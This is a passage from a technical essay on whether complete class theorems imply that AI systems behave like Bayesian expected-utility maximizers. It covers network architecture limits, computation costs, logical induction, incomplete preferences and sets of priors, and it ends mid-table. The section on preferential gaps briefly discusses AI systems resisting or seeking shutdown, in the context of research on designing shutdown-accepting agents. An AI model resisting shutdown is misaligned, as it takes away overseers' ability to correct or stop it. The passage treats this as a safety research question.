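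Suppose the unknown mean θ must lie between −1 and 1. Reporting x is still not Bayes, so the theorem implies that some policy beats it by a fixed margin in every state. One such policy reports x when x is between −1 and 1, and otherwise reports whichever of −1 and 1 is closer to x. Its risk is at most about 0.52, compared with 1 for reporting x.

Duanmu and Roy's more general theorem uses *nonstandard analysis*, a branch of mathematical logic that adds infinitely large numbers and *infinitesimals*, which are larger than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If priors may use these added numbers, the theorem requires almost no conditions beyond finite risks, losses with a lower bound and policies that can randomize freely. A policy is extended admissible if and only if, for some such prior, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the lowest that any ordinary policy achieves.

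The proof adapts the separating-surface argument from the finite case. Nonstandard analysis can fit all the ordinary states into a *hyperfinite* set, which is infinite but obeys the same elementary logical rules as a finite one. The argument then works almost as before, and the tilt of the surface gives the prior, whose weights may now be infinitesimal. In the normal-mean example, a suitable prior has an infinite variance K, which makes the excess 1/(K + 1) infinitesimal. In the coin example, the prior puts all its weight on a coin with an infinitesimal probability of heads.

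Reporting three observations also passes this test, because 3/(K + 1) is infinitesimal. The James–Stein estimator does better everywhere, but its advantage approaches zero far from the origin, so no fixed margin separates it from reporting x everywhere.

In *Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) closed this gap. They proved that a policy is non-dominated if and only if it is Bayes, compared with all ordinary policies, for a prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. Their proof begins with a finite list of rival policies. If no rival on the list and no lottery over them matches or dominates a policy, some finite set of states is enough to show it. The finite theorem supplies a prior that gives each of those states positive weight. Nonstandard analysis then extends the result to all states and all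 rivals at once.

In this extended sense, step 2 of the argument about AI holds in all these problems. But the prior may not help much to predict what an agent will do next. In the flood problem, a prior consistent with moving must put at least half its weight on floods higher than any ordinary number of metres. It can divide the rest among ordinary floods in almost any way, so we can learn very little from the decision to move about which of them the town expects.

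### What can go wrong for a finite network

A language model has a finite vocabulary of V *tokens* (the pieces of text it processes) and a context of n tokens, so there are at most Vⁿ full sequences. In forecasting, the only relevant feature of a state is the probability it assigns to each of these sequences, so a state can be written as a finite table of probabilities that add up to 1. A policy is also a finite table, with one forecast for each possible beginning of a sequence. For three coin flips, the state is a table of eight probabilities and the policy is a table of seven forecasts: one before any flip, two after the first and four after the second.

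If L(x) is the policy's total loss on a sequence x, then

risk(state, policy) = sum over sequences of P(x | state) × L(x)

The risk is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the state's table, so it changes continuously with them. If the total loss lies between 0 and some bound B, changing the probabilities by a total of d changes the risk by at most B × d. The set of all tables is compact because the entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the set of the states' tables contains its limits, and the network can implement every policy table, Duanmu and Roy's theorem for compact spaces applies, so any non-dominated policy is Bayes for an ordinary prior.

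Most of the failures above therefore cannot occur. A network with finitely many possible outputs has only finitely many walls to choose from, so moving is Bayes for a prior under which the flood is expected to be higher than all of them. If the set of states leaves out a limit, as in the coin problem, a non-dominated policy may still not be exactly Bayes for any prior. But for every ε > 0 it is within ε of Bayes for some prior, because states with nearby tables give every policy nearly the same risk.

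The practical lesson of the James–Stein example still holds in finite problems. If a network receives the three observations as rounded numbers with a large upper limit on their size, the risks barely change. With K = 299, reporting the observations is still only about 0.01 worse than the best policy on average, but when all three means are zero, the James–Stein estimator's risk is about a third lower than the risk of reporting the observations.

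Log loss is an exception because it has no upper bound. Forecasting a zero probability of heads incurs no loss if the coin never lands heads, but an infinite expected loss for any other coin, so the risk jumps. Networks usually avoid zeros by using a *softmax*, a function that gives every token a positive probability. This keeps each policy's risk finite and continuous, but a best policy may not exist. If the only state is a coin that never lands heads, halving the forecast probability of heads always lowers the loss, so every policy is dominated. Duanmu and Roy's problem with a freely chosen positive loss has the same structure, and neither problem has even an extended admissible policy. Setting a fixed minimum probability for every token prevents the jump in risk and ensures that a best policy exists in the coin example. If the minimum is one in a million, the log loss on a single token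 never exceeds 13.8.

Unlimited horizons are the other exception, because the table of probabilities is then infinite. Suppose a policy forecasts every flip of a coin for ever, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and its risk is its long-run average squared error. After t flips, it forecasts 0.5 if the share of heads so far is within √(ln t / t) of one half, and 0 otherwise. With a fair coin, it eventually settles on 0.5, and its risk is 0.25. With any other coin, it eventually settles on 0, and its risk equals the probability of heads. The risk therefore jumps from 0.25 to about 0.5 if the coin is even slightly biased. If the sequence stops after a fixed number of flips, the average loss changes continuously with the probability of heads. When that probability is 0.5001, the policy needs about two billion flips before its margin is narrow enough to exclude one half.

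## Policies limited by what a network can represent or compute

The finite theorem applies to a policy that no randomized policy dominates. Training compares a network only with other settings of its weights, and the network may be unable to randomize between two settings or average them. A non-dominated policy may then not be optimal under any prior, even with two states and three actions.

### Three actions without a coin

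*Complete Class* gives an example with two states, no observation and four actions. We can ignore the fourth action because each of the others dominates it. Restated as losses, the outcomes of action A are (9, 0), meaning 9 in the first state and 0 in the second. Action B has losses (0, 9), and action C has (8, 8).

If the agent must pick one action without randomising, nothing dominates C, because A is worse in the first state and B is worse in the second. Yet C is at least 3.5 worse than the best action under every prior. If the first state has probability p, A has an average loss of 9p and B has 9(1 − p), so the lower of the two is never above 4.5, while C's average loss is always 8. The approximate version of the theorem also fails, because neither A nor B beats C in both states by any margin.

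The theorem holds again if the policy can randomize between A and B. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives (4.5, 4.5), which dominates C. Any lottery that picks A with a probability from 1/9 to 8/9, and B otherwise, also dominates C.

Duanmu and Roy therefore define their terms relative to a class of policies. A policy is non-dominated among a class if no member of the class dominates it, and Bayes among the class if, for some prior, no member has a lower average risk. The separating-hyperplane proof works within a class if its risk set is convex, or under the weaker condition that, for every lottery over members, some single member has no higher risk than the lottery in any state. For neural networks, the question is whether such a member exists for every lottery.

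### When averaging can replace randomizing

Averaging forecasts is often at least as good as choosing among them by lottery. A loss is *convex* if the loss of an average action is never higher than the average of the actions' losses. Log loss and squared error are both convex. Suppose one predictor gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. If the coin lands heads, their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, so picking one of them with equal probability has an expected loss of 1.20. The averaged forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and by symmetry the same holds for tails. Duanmu and Roy prove that, under a convex loss, replacing a lottery over finitely many policies with its average action doesn't raise the risk in any state.

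This requires actions that can be averaged, which rules out choices such as whether to take an umbrella or whether to pick A or B. It also requires the right loss. If a forecaster's loss is 0 when it gives the actual outcome more than 50% probability and 1 otherwise, the two predictors above have an average loss of 0.5, but the averaged forecast always has a loss of 1.

Finally, the network must be able to produce the averaged forecast for every input. Most networks output scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Log loss is convex in both the scores and the probabilities, so averaging either would work. But the average of two networks' outputs may be a function that no network of the same size can compute.

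### Networks of a fixed size

A simple example is a network with one hidden unit, which computes c × max(0, ax) from an input x and two weights, a and c. The nonlinear step at a hidden unit is called its *activation function*, and this network uses a common one, max(0, ·), known as the *ReLU*. The only inputs are 1 and −1. The correct output is max(0, x) in the first of two states and max(0, −x) in the second. The loss is the squared error summed over both inputs.

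| Network | Risk in the first state | Risk in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 0 | 2 |
| max(0, −x) | 2 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ max(0, x) + ½ max(0, −x), which needs two hidden units | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With one unit, the network can give a nonzero output for 1 or for −1, but not for both. Any nonzero output for 1 raises the risk in the second state above 1, and any nonzero output for −1 raises it above 1 in the first state. So no one-unit network dominates the network that always outputs 0. But for every prior, some one-unit network has an average risk of 0.75 or less, so the zero network is not Bayes within its class. As with action C, an average dominates it, but a network needs a second unit to represent that average.

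Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the functions a network can compute with a fixed number of layers and units do not form a convex set unless the activation function is a polynomial. None of the common activation functions is a polynomial. Their proof counts *centres*, functions whose line segment to every other member stays inside the set. A network class can have at most as many linearly independent centres (none a weighted sum of the others) as it has weights. In a convex set every member is a centre, so a convex class would contain only finitely many linearly independent functions. But shifting a function such as the ReLU along its input produces infinitely many.

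Petersen and colleagues show that, for ReLU and several other common activation functions, an average of networks can be arbitrarily far from every network in the set. A network's last layer can multiply its output by any number, so scaling up all the outputs turns a small gap into a large one. The theorem therefore gives little information about the size of the gaps when outputs stay in an ordinary range.

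Attention layers, which combine information across positions in a transformer, have the same problem. *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties* (Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a small attention layer without the usual softmax. Each of two tokens is a pair of numbers (p, q), and the layer outputs one number per token. The six coefficients of two quadratic expressions in p and q specify the layer's function. The layer can only produce pairs of expressions with a common factor, which form a five-dimensional surface in the six-dimensional space of coefficients. It can produce p² with 0 and 0 with q², but not their average, p²/2 with q²/2, because these have no common factor. A layer that adds the outputs of two attention heads could produce this average.

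### Classes with no best network

Network classes may also fail to be closed, meaning that a sequence of networks can approach a function that no network in the class computes. Suppose the correct answer is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and a one-unit network outputs 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The output gets closer to the correct answer as the weight k grows but doesn't reach it for any finite k, so every such network is dominated by another with a larger k.

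Petersen and colleagues prove that this happens with all the usual activation functions if closeness means a small average error. If closeness means a small error at every input, the result still holds for most activation functions, but they conjecture that the class of ReLU networks is closed and prove it for networks with two layers. When a target function has no best approximation in the class, any sequence of networks whose error approaches the lowest possible value must have weights that grow without limit. Capping the weights makes the class closed. For ReLU networks in which some connections are fixed at zero, *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (2023) shows that a best network exists for every finite dataset only if the set of outputs the networks can produce on any finite list of inputs is closed.

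For transformers, the answer depends on the softmax. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) proves that the functions of a single attention layer without a softmax form a closed set. A softmax divides the layer's attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 100%. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which the lowest loss requires giving one token all the attention. With two tokens, a 99% share requires a score difference of 4.6 and a 99.9999% share requires 13.8. A 100% share would require an infinite difference, so the layer's weights would have to grow without limit to reach the lowest loss.

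Non-convexity matters more than non-closedness for the argument about AI. The step from a non-dominated policy to a prior doesn't use closedness. Also, a computer stores each weight with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many possible settings, and some setting is always best. But a finite set containing more than one function is never convex.

### Larger networks, ensembles and sampling

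Developers could address this limit by using a bigger network. Two networks placed side by side, with their outputs halved and added, form a single network of twice the width that computes their average. This removes the problem in the one-unit example, because two units can produce any pair of outputs for the inputs 1 and −1. An *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks whose forecasts are averaged, computes the same average without merging the networks.

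Size also helps more generally. Petersen and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. Suppose that for every policy, including every lottery, some network in the class has a risk at most ε higher in each state. Then any network that is non-dominated within the class is within ε of Bayes for some prior, even compared with all policies. If some lottery beat this network by more than ε in every state, the network approximating the lottery would also beat the original network in every state, so the original would be dominated within the class. Since no lottery can do this, the approximate theorem for finitely many states implies that such a prior exists.

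How small ε is for a real network is an empirical question. A network with enough units for every possible input can produce any table of outputs, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has 50,000^1,000 possible full-length inputs, far more than any network has weights. A mixture may also need up to k + 1 policies to reproduce the risks of a lottery when there are k states, and a wider class of networks usually has gaps of its own.

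Language models can also randomize by sampling their outputs. A model that gives A and B a probability of 50% each and samples one has the risks (4.5, 4.5), so action C is no longer a problem. This works well when the model makes one decision. When the right probabilities depend on the input, a network that mixes the behaviour of two others has to average their probabilities for each action on every input, and a network of the same size may be unable to compute that. Sampling also doesn't help a predictor under log loss, because the loss depends on the stated probabilities and not on the token drawn afterwards.

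### Best on average within a class

A policy with the lowest average risk in its class for some prior is, by definition, Bayes within that class, whatever the class's shape. So if training found the network with the lowest average loss over the task prior, that network would be Bayes within its class for that prior. A process that only removed dominated networks could instead stop at the zero network or at action C. Which of these descriptions fits training better is a separate question.

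A predictor can be Bayes within a class without updating on evidence. Suppose a predictor faces one of the two coins from earlier, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, with even odds between them. It has no memory, so it must give the same forecast for every flip. The best constant forecast is 70% heads, so a predictor that always gives it is Bayes among memoryless predictors for the task prior. But it isn't Bayes among all predictors for any prior over these two coins. Only even prior odds give a first forecast of 70%, and with those odds the forecast after one head must be 76%.

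Other predictors also dominate the constant forecast. A predictor that starts at 70% and updates on the first flip has an expected loss on the second flip of 0.774 with the fair coin and 0.412 with the biased coin. The constant forecast has expected losses of 0.780 and 0.441.

Small changes in architecture may create gaps like this in transformers. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) reports on 13 variants of a small transformer trained on a recall task with noise. Six failed to reach the lowest expected loss possible for any predictor. In five of these six, the final processing layer received only the last item of the input, not the attention layer's summary of the whole sequence. This pattern suggests that the architecture caused the failures, although training could also be responsible.

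### When exact updating takes too long

A network may also be unable to behave like an exact Bayesian because the calculation is too long. For example, a *pseudorandom generator* is a program from cryptography that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose each training sequence is a generator's 1,000-bit output for a random 128-bit key. An exact Bayesian would keep track of all 2^128 possible keys. After somewhat more than 128 bits, usually only one key would fit, and the Bayesian could predict the rest of the string with certainty. If different keys give different strings, its total log loss would be 128 × ln 2, or about 89 nats.

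In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) proves that efficient predictors cannot come close to this if the generator is secure. Forecasting 50% for every bit gives a total loss of 693 here, and any efficient predictor whose loss is no higher must be almost identical to that constant forecast. The theorem concerns what happens as the strings get longer, so the numbers for 1,000 bits are only an illustration.

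Forecasting 50% every time is Bayesian under a prior that puts all its probability on a fair coin, but not under the task prior or any other prior over the keys, because all of those eventually lead to certainty about the remaining bits. An efficient network trained on this data could therefore look perfectly Bayesian, but with a prior that leaves out the process that generated the data.

Fortnow also describes a case where a good network exists but training cannot find it. Each sequence consists of an encrypted message followed by the original, and every sequence uses the same key. A network with the key stored in its weights could decrypt the first half and predict the second with certainty. A training method that reliably found those weights from examples would break the cipher.

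### Charging for computation

We can add a penalty for long calculations to the loss, or we can rule them out. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes between penalizing computation and limiting what an agent can compute. A network of fixed size has a limit, while the penalty applies when a developer pays for each second of running time.

In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) model the loss from computation by letting the agent choose a program instead of an action. In one example, the agent has to tell whether a number below 2^40 is prime. If we convert the paper's utilities to losses, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and passing has a loss of 9. A program that runs for more than 2^20 steps (about a million) has an extra loss of 10. Without this extra loss, the best policy would be to calculate the answer. With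 it, a slow program that is always right has a loss of 10, so it is better to pass.

An agent who doesn't know whether a prime number is prime also has to consider states in which it isn't. Halpern and Pass allow such states, which philosophers call "impossible" possible worlds. The usual theorems assume that every state could really occur.

They also show that a small penalty for using evidence can make it optimal to ignore most of it. In the earlier example of the low and high coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, suppose the guesser has even prior odds, loses 1 for a wrong guess and 0.02 for each flip looked at, and decides in advance how many flips to look at.

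| Flips examined | Chance of a wrong guess | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.158 |
| 7 | 0.033 | 0.173 |

The best choice is to look at only five flips, however many are available. Someone who thought examining more flips had no downside would see the guesser as ignoring strong evidence. Halpern and Pass use the same mechanism to explain how two people who receive the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions. If their starting beliefs differ slightly, one may become confident early and stop reading, while the other keeps reading and is persuaded by later evidence.

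These agents still minimize expected loss, but they choose among programs. If randomizing adds no loss, the risk of a lottery over programs is the average of their risks, including any loss from running them, and the finite theorem applies to any finite list of programs. The theorem may not apply if randomizing adds loss. Suppose it adds a loss of 4 in the three-action example. A fair coin toss between A and B then has risks of (8.5, 8.5) and doesn't dominate C. No other lottery does either, so C is again non-dominated without being Bayes for any prior.

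Game theory has a similar problem. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always makes the same move, and 2 for using one that randomizes. A player who randomizes can then gain by switching to a fixed move that does at least as well against the opponent, because the penalty is smaller. But any fixed move loses to another fixed move, so the game has no equilibrium. An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist if randomizing carries no extra penalty and certain other conditions hold.

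### Logical induction

Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to fit into the Bayesian picture. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that the digit is a 7, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. Probability theory requires a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, a standard that nobody with limited time can meet.

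*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard and an algorithm that meets it. Each day, the reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process slowly publishes proofs, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay bounded while the possible profits grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some power of n.

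The prices then come to reflect mathematical patterns that an efficient method can detect. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that a trader could otherwise use such a method to make unlimited profits. One such trader buys a statement whenever it is cheaper than its double negation, and sells the double negation. Another bets on the distant digits of π. If no efficient method can predict those digits, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10%, even though every digit is already determined.

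The resulting reasoner is not exactly Bayesian, because its prices are only guaranteed to obey the laws of probability in the limit of infinite time. On any given day, they may violate those laws in ways that no efficient trader has yet found. The standard also concerns exploitation rather than loss, so it isn't a complete class theorem. Still, it shows one way the conclusion can weaken when rivals are limited to efficient ones. The reasoner is also very different from real networks. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, does not make decisions and offers only poor bounds on how soon its good properties appear.

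### Environments that respond to the policy

In all these problems except those with a penalty for coin tosses, a lottery's risk is the average of the risks of the policies in it. The risk can also differ from this average when other people or programs react to the policy.

Suppose depositors run on a bank if a forecaster publishes a probability of at least 0.5 that they will, and the forecaster's loss is the squared error. A forecast of 0 prevents a run and a forecast of 1 causes one, so both have a loss of 0. Their average, 0.5, causes a run and has a loss of 0.25. Averaging forecasts can no longer replace randomizing, because the loss is not convex in the forecast once the depositors' reaction is included. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, and the depositors see only the published number, the loss is always 0.

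Suppose the depositors can read the forecaster's program and react to its average forecast. If the program always publishes 0 or always 1, its risk is still 0. But if it tosses a coin to choose between them, its average forecast is 50%, so there is always a run, and half the time the published forecast is 0. The lottery has a risk of 0.5, although both policies in it have a risk of 0.

The effect can also go the other way. A guard reads a burglar's program and watches whichever of two doors the burglar is more likely to use. The guard always catches a burglar who uses a fixed door, but a burglar who chooses by tossing a fair coin escapes half the time.

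Garrabrant and colleagues face a reaction of this kind in their market, because a statement can refer to its own price. For example, one statement is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would balance the market. They therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. This makes stable prices possible but does not make the risk of a lottery equal to an average.

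The finite theorem can still apply when the environment reacts only to the action taken, because the states can include those reactions. If the environment reacts to the policy's probabilities themselves, the risk set may not be convex, even when policies can randomize freely. There may then be no separating hyperplane, and a non-dominated policy may again not be optimal under any prior.

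## Incomplete preferences and sets of priors

Every proof so far assigns each action a single numerical loss in each state. Any two numbers can be compared, so an agent with such a loss has *complete* preferences, meaning that given two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects that writers on AI safety have taken completeness for granted. Most of the theorems they cite don't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Without completeness there may be no real-valued loss, and then the proof has no risk set and no separating surface whose tilt could serve as a prior.

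### Gaps and the money pump

Someone who always ends up choosing one of two options can still have incomplete preferences. There are two ways to lack a preference, which Thornley distinguishes by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills. If adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes them prefer it, they were indifferent. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them without a preference. A lack of preference that survives some small improvement or worsening is a *preferential gap*, and an agent with even one gap has incomplete preferences.

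Gaps seem to expose an agent to a money pump. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A now or move on to a second choice between B and A-minus. Moving on is acceptable because it may lead to B, which isn't worse than A. Taking A-minus is then also acceptable, because A-minus isn't worse than B. But an agent that does both ends up with A-minus when it could have had A.

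The agent's preferences don't require it to do both, though. Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down A must then take B.

Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and that it knows in advance which trades it will face and can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. Under these assumptions, the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. If it did, the agent, having given up A, would have to reject an option X because it is worse than A, and take an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A. But an agent reasoning backwards would have seen that everything beyond the first choice was worse than A, so it would have taken A. An agent without this foresight might still end up with A-minus,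 but Thornley blames that on its lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, not on its preferences.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that money pumps can supply the missing assumptions. For transitivity, he used a pump like the one in the taxi example. For completeness, he argued that an agent with a gap doesn't object to a swap across the gap, so a trader can use such swaps to complete a cycle. The rest of the argument would then follow from the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, not an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. The second pump fails against an agent that follows the rule about rejected options.

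Yudkowsky then said that what matters is domination, whether or not anyone can represent the agent as maximizing expected utility. He argued that one could just as well say the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which is a complete preference. Yudkowsky demanded a powerful system that is neither Bayesian nor dominated, and Thornley offered an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with the preferences over A, A-minus and B described above. The exchange ended with Yudkowsky asking what the agent would actually do under a couple of different observations, and Thornley asking what "incoherent" meant if not "fails to maximize expected utility".

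Suppose an agent prefers A to A-minus and sees either a green light or a red one. Under green it can have A-minus or B, and it takes A-minus. Under red it can have A or B, and it takes B. No complete ranking fits both these choices and the agent's preference, because A-minus would have to be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, which would make A-minus at least as good as A. But the agent doesn't pass up anything it prefers to what it takes in either state, so the policy isn't dominated state by state.

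The verdict changes if the two lights are equally likely and we compare lotteries. The agent gets an even chance of A-minus or B. By making the opposite choice under each light, it would get an even chance of A or B, which is better. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines this conflict between judging gambles by the chances they give of each outcome and judging them state by state. The complete class theorem uses the state-by-state comparison, and by that standard the behaviour in Thornley's example is not dominated. But an agent that knows the odds and plans ahead has good reason to avoid it.

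Other commenters asked how much the exception matters. One argued that Thornley had only replaced completeness with assumptions about foresight and a special rule, and that an agent with a single gap in its preferences hardly differs from an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave very differently. Another commenter gave the example of an agent with no exchange rate between apples and bananas, which prefers one basket to another only if the first has at least as many of each.

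Thornley also accepted that a search for the most powerful possible agent could well produce something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He was mainly arguing against the idea that a powerful agent with gaps in its preferences would later have to close them.

### Do the gaps last?

Whether preferential gaps last matters because Thornley hopes to use them to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Any small advantage to resisting or seeking shutdown would lead an indifferent agent to do so, but it wouldn't necessarily sway an agent with a preferential gap.

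Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned the rule about rejected options into a formal procedure for choosing among whole plans, and proved that an agent using it never pursues a dominated plan, even when chance events intervene. Petersen thinks the agent's choices don't gradually make it act as if its preferences were complete, because what it happens to do is not all that it may do. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water may head for either. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both plans were acceptable at the start. If the agent later meets options it had never considered, it may come to behave as if some gaps in its preferences had closed, but Petersen proves that others always stay open.

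John Wentworth and David Lorell come to a different conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?*, which treats a system with incomplete preferences as a market or committee whose members each have complete preferences. The members can sign contracts that fill in the missing preferences. For example, suppose a committee of two acts only when both agree, and a coin toss will decide which of two proposals comes up. The first proposal lowers one member's loss by 10 and raises the other's by 1, and the second does the reverse. Without a contract, the committee rejects whichever comes up. If the members agree before the toss to approve whichever comes up, each member's expected loss falls by 4.5.

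Petersen's procedure would also stop this committee from planning to reject both proposals. But it would allow a plan to approve only the first, which lowers one member's expected loss by 5 and raises the other's by 0.5, because the first member does better under that plan than under the contract. In this example, avoiding dominated plans narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Real committees may go further, since members who can bargain have a reason to settle on one plan.

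*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) agrees with Thornley. It says that the most extensive set of money-pump arguments, from Gustafsson (2022), first argues for completeness and then relies on it to derive the other axioms. It adds that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires completeness. They require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without creating a contradiction.

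### A theorem about choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, tries to avoid assuming any preferences. An agent faces a numbered list of lotteries and picks one, possibly at random. The first axiom is that its choice depends only on the list. The second applies when a leader appoints a successor before knowing which of several lists the successor will face. If some candidate would get the same results as the leader from every list, the leader's choice must produce the same results as appointing that candidate. The post proves that the agents satisfying both axioms are exactly the expected-utility maximizers.

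A leader that always takes the first item on a list shows how arbitrary behaviour fails. It gets an apple from (apple, banana) and a banana from (banana, apple). Suppose it has two candidates for a successor, who is equally likely to face either list. The first candidate acts like the leader, so it has an even chance of getting each fruit, while the second always gets an apple. The leader should appoint the first candidate.

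Now replace the second list with (apple, apple). The first candidate would take the banana from the other list, so appointing this candidate still gives an even chance of each fruit. The second candidate acts like the leader and always gets an apple, so the leader should appoint the second. But in both cases the leader faces the same list of lotteries, an even chance of each fruit and then a certain apple. The first axiom requires the leader to choose the same way both times, so it fails the second axiom in one of the cases.

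The theorem doesn't cover an agent that follows Thornley's rule. Whether that agent may take A-minus depends on what it turned down earlier, which violates the first axiom. The theorem also assumes lotteries with known probabilities, so it yields utilities but no prior.

Its definition of expected utility is also broader than usual because it lets a second utility function break ties left by the first, a third break any that remain, and so on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a ranking of this kind to give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over a robot's other tasks. Such preferences can be complete and still not fit any real-valued loss. Suppose the worst possible loss from the tasks is 100. If even a one-in-a-million chance of ignoring the instruction must be worse than that, ignoring it needs a loss above 100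 million. Smaller chances need larger losses, so no finite loss is large enough for every nonzero chance.

### When losses come in two kinds

Part of the complete class theorem still holds without an exchange rate between losses. Suppose the person in the umbrella problem dislikes both carrying an umbrella and getting wet, but can't weigh one against the other. We then have to compare policies on each loss separately. "Take it if dark" no longer dominates "take it if clear", because it means carrying the umbrella on 80% of rainy days instead of 20%.

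However, a lottery still dominates "take it if clear". Someone who follows "take it if dark" with probability 1/4, and otherwise never takes the umbrella, carries it on 20% of rainy days, the same as under "take it if clear", but on only 5% of dry days instead of 80%.

The finite proof works here if we treat each combination of a state and a kind of loss as a separate coordinate. Carrying the umbrella in the rain, getting wet, and carrying the umbrella on a dry day then each have their own weight. A non-dominated policy minimizes some weighted sum of these losses, but each weight combines the probability of a state with how much the loss matters. "Take it if dark" suits someone with a 10% prior on rain who finds getting wet ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, as well as someone with a 60% prior who finds getting wet only twice as bad.

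Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* derives a similar result from axioms. Without the completeness axiom, preferences are represented by a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. At least one member of the set separates into a probability distribution and a utility function, but the others need not.

### Sets of priors

An agent can also have a complete loss but no single prior. Suppose someone is asked to guess whether a coin is the low one or the high one without seeing a flip, and knows only that the probability of the high coin is between 25% and 75%. A wrong guess has a loss of 1, a right guess has a loss of 0, and passing has a loss of 0.6. The numbers come from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues), with gains converted to losses.

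| Option | Expected loss if the high coin has probability 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess low | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Guess high | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Pass | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose the guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An option is *E-admissible* if it is best under at least one prior in the set. It is *maximal* if no single alternative is better under every prior in the set. Without the coin toss, passing is maximal, because guessing low is worse than passing at one end of the range and guessing high is worse at the other. But passing isn't E-admissible, because under every prior at least one of the guesses has an expected loss of 0.5 or less. A guesser who minimizes the worst expected loss would still pass, even though passing is the only option that isn't E-admissible.

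Tossing a coin removes the disagreement, since it beats passing under every prior. Schervish and colleagues prove that this holds whenever there are finitely many states and the set of priors is convex and includes its boundary. In that case, if an option isn't E-admissible, some mixture of E-admissible options is better under every prior in the set. Even with mixing, the two rules can differ if the set includes only part of its boundary.

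Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives another example, in which the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. With payoffs converted to losses, one option that is maximal but not E-admissible loses 1.65 whichever way the coin lands. One rival loses 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and another loses 1 on heads and 2 on tails. Choosing the first rival 20% of the time and the second 80% gives an expected loss of 1.6 either way.

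If the set contains every possible prior, being better under every prior is the same as being better in every state, and the result of Schervish and colleagues becomes the finite theorem. A smaller set makes the standard stricter, because an option must be best under a prior in that set. In both cases, a non-dominated choice is best under some single prior, as long as we treat everything the agent will do as one decision.

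The two tickets from the Dutch book example show why this condition matters. Each costs 60 cents, and one pays $1 if it rains while the other pays $1 if it stays dry. Suppose the buyer's priors on rain range from 25% to 75%.

| Plan | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Priors on rain for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | 40% to 60% |
| Buy only the rain ticket | −$0.40 | $0.60 | 60% or more |
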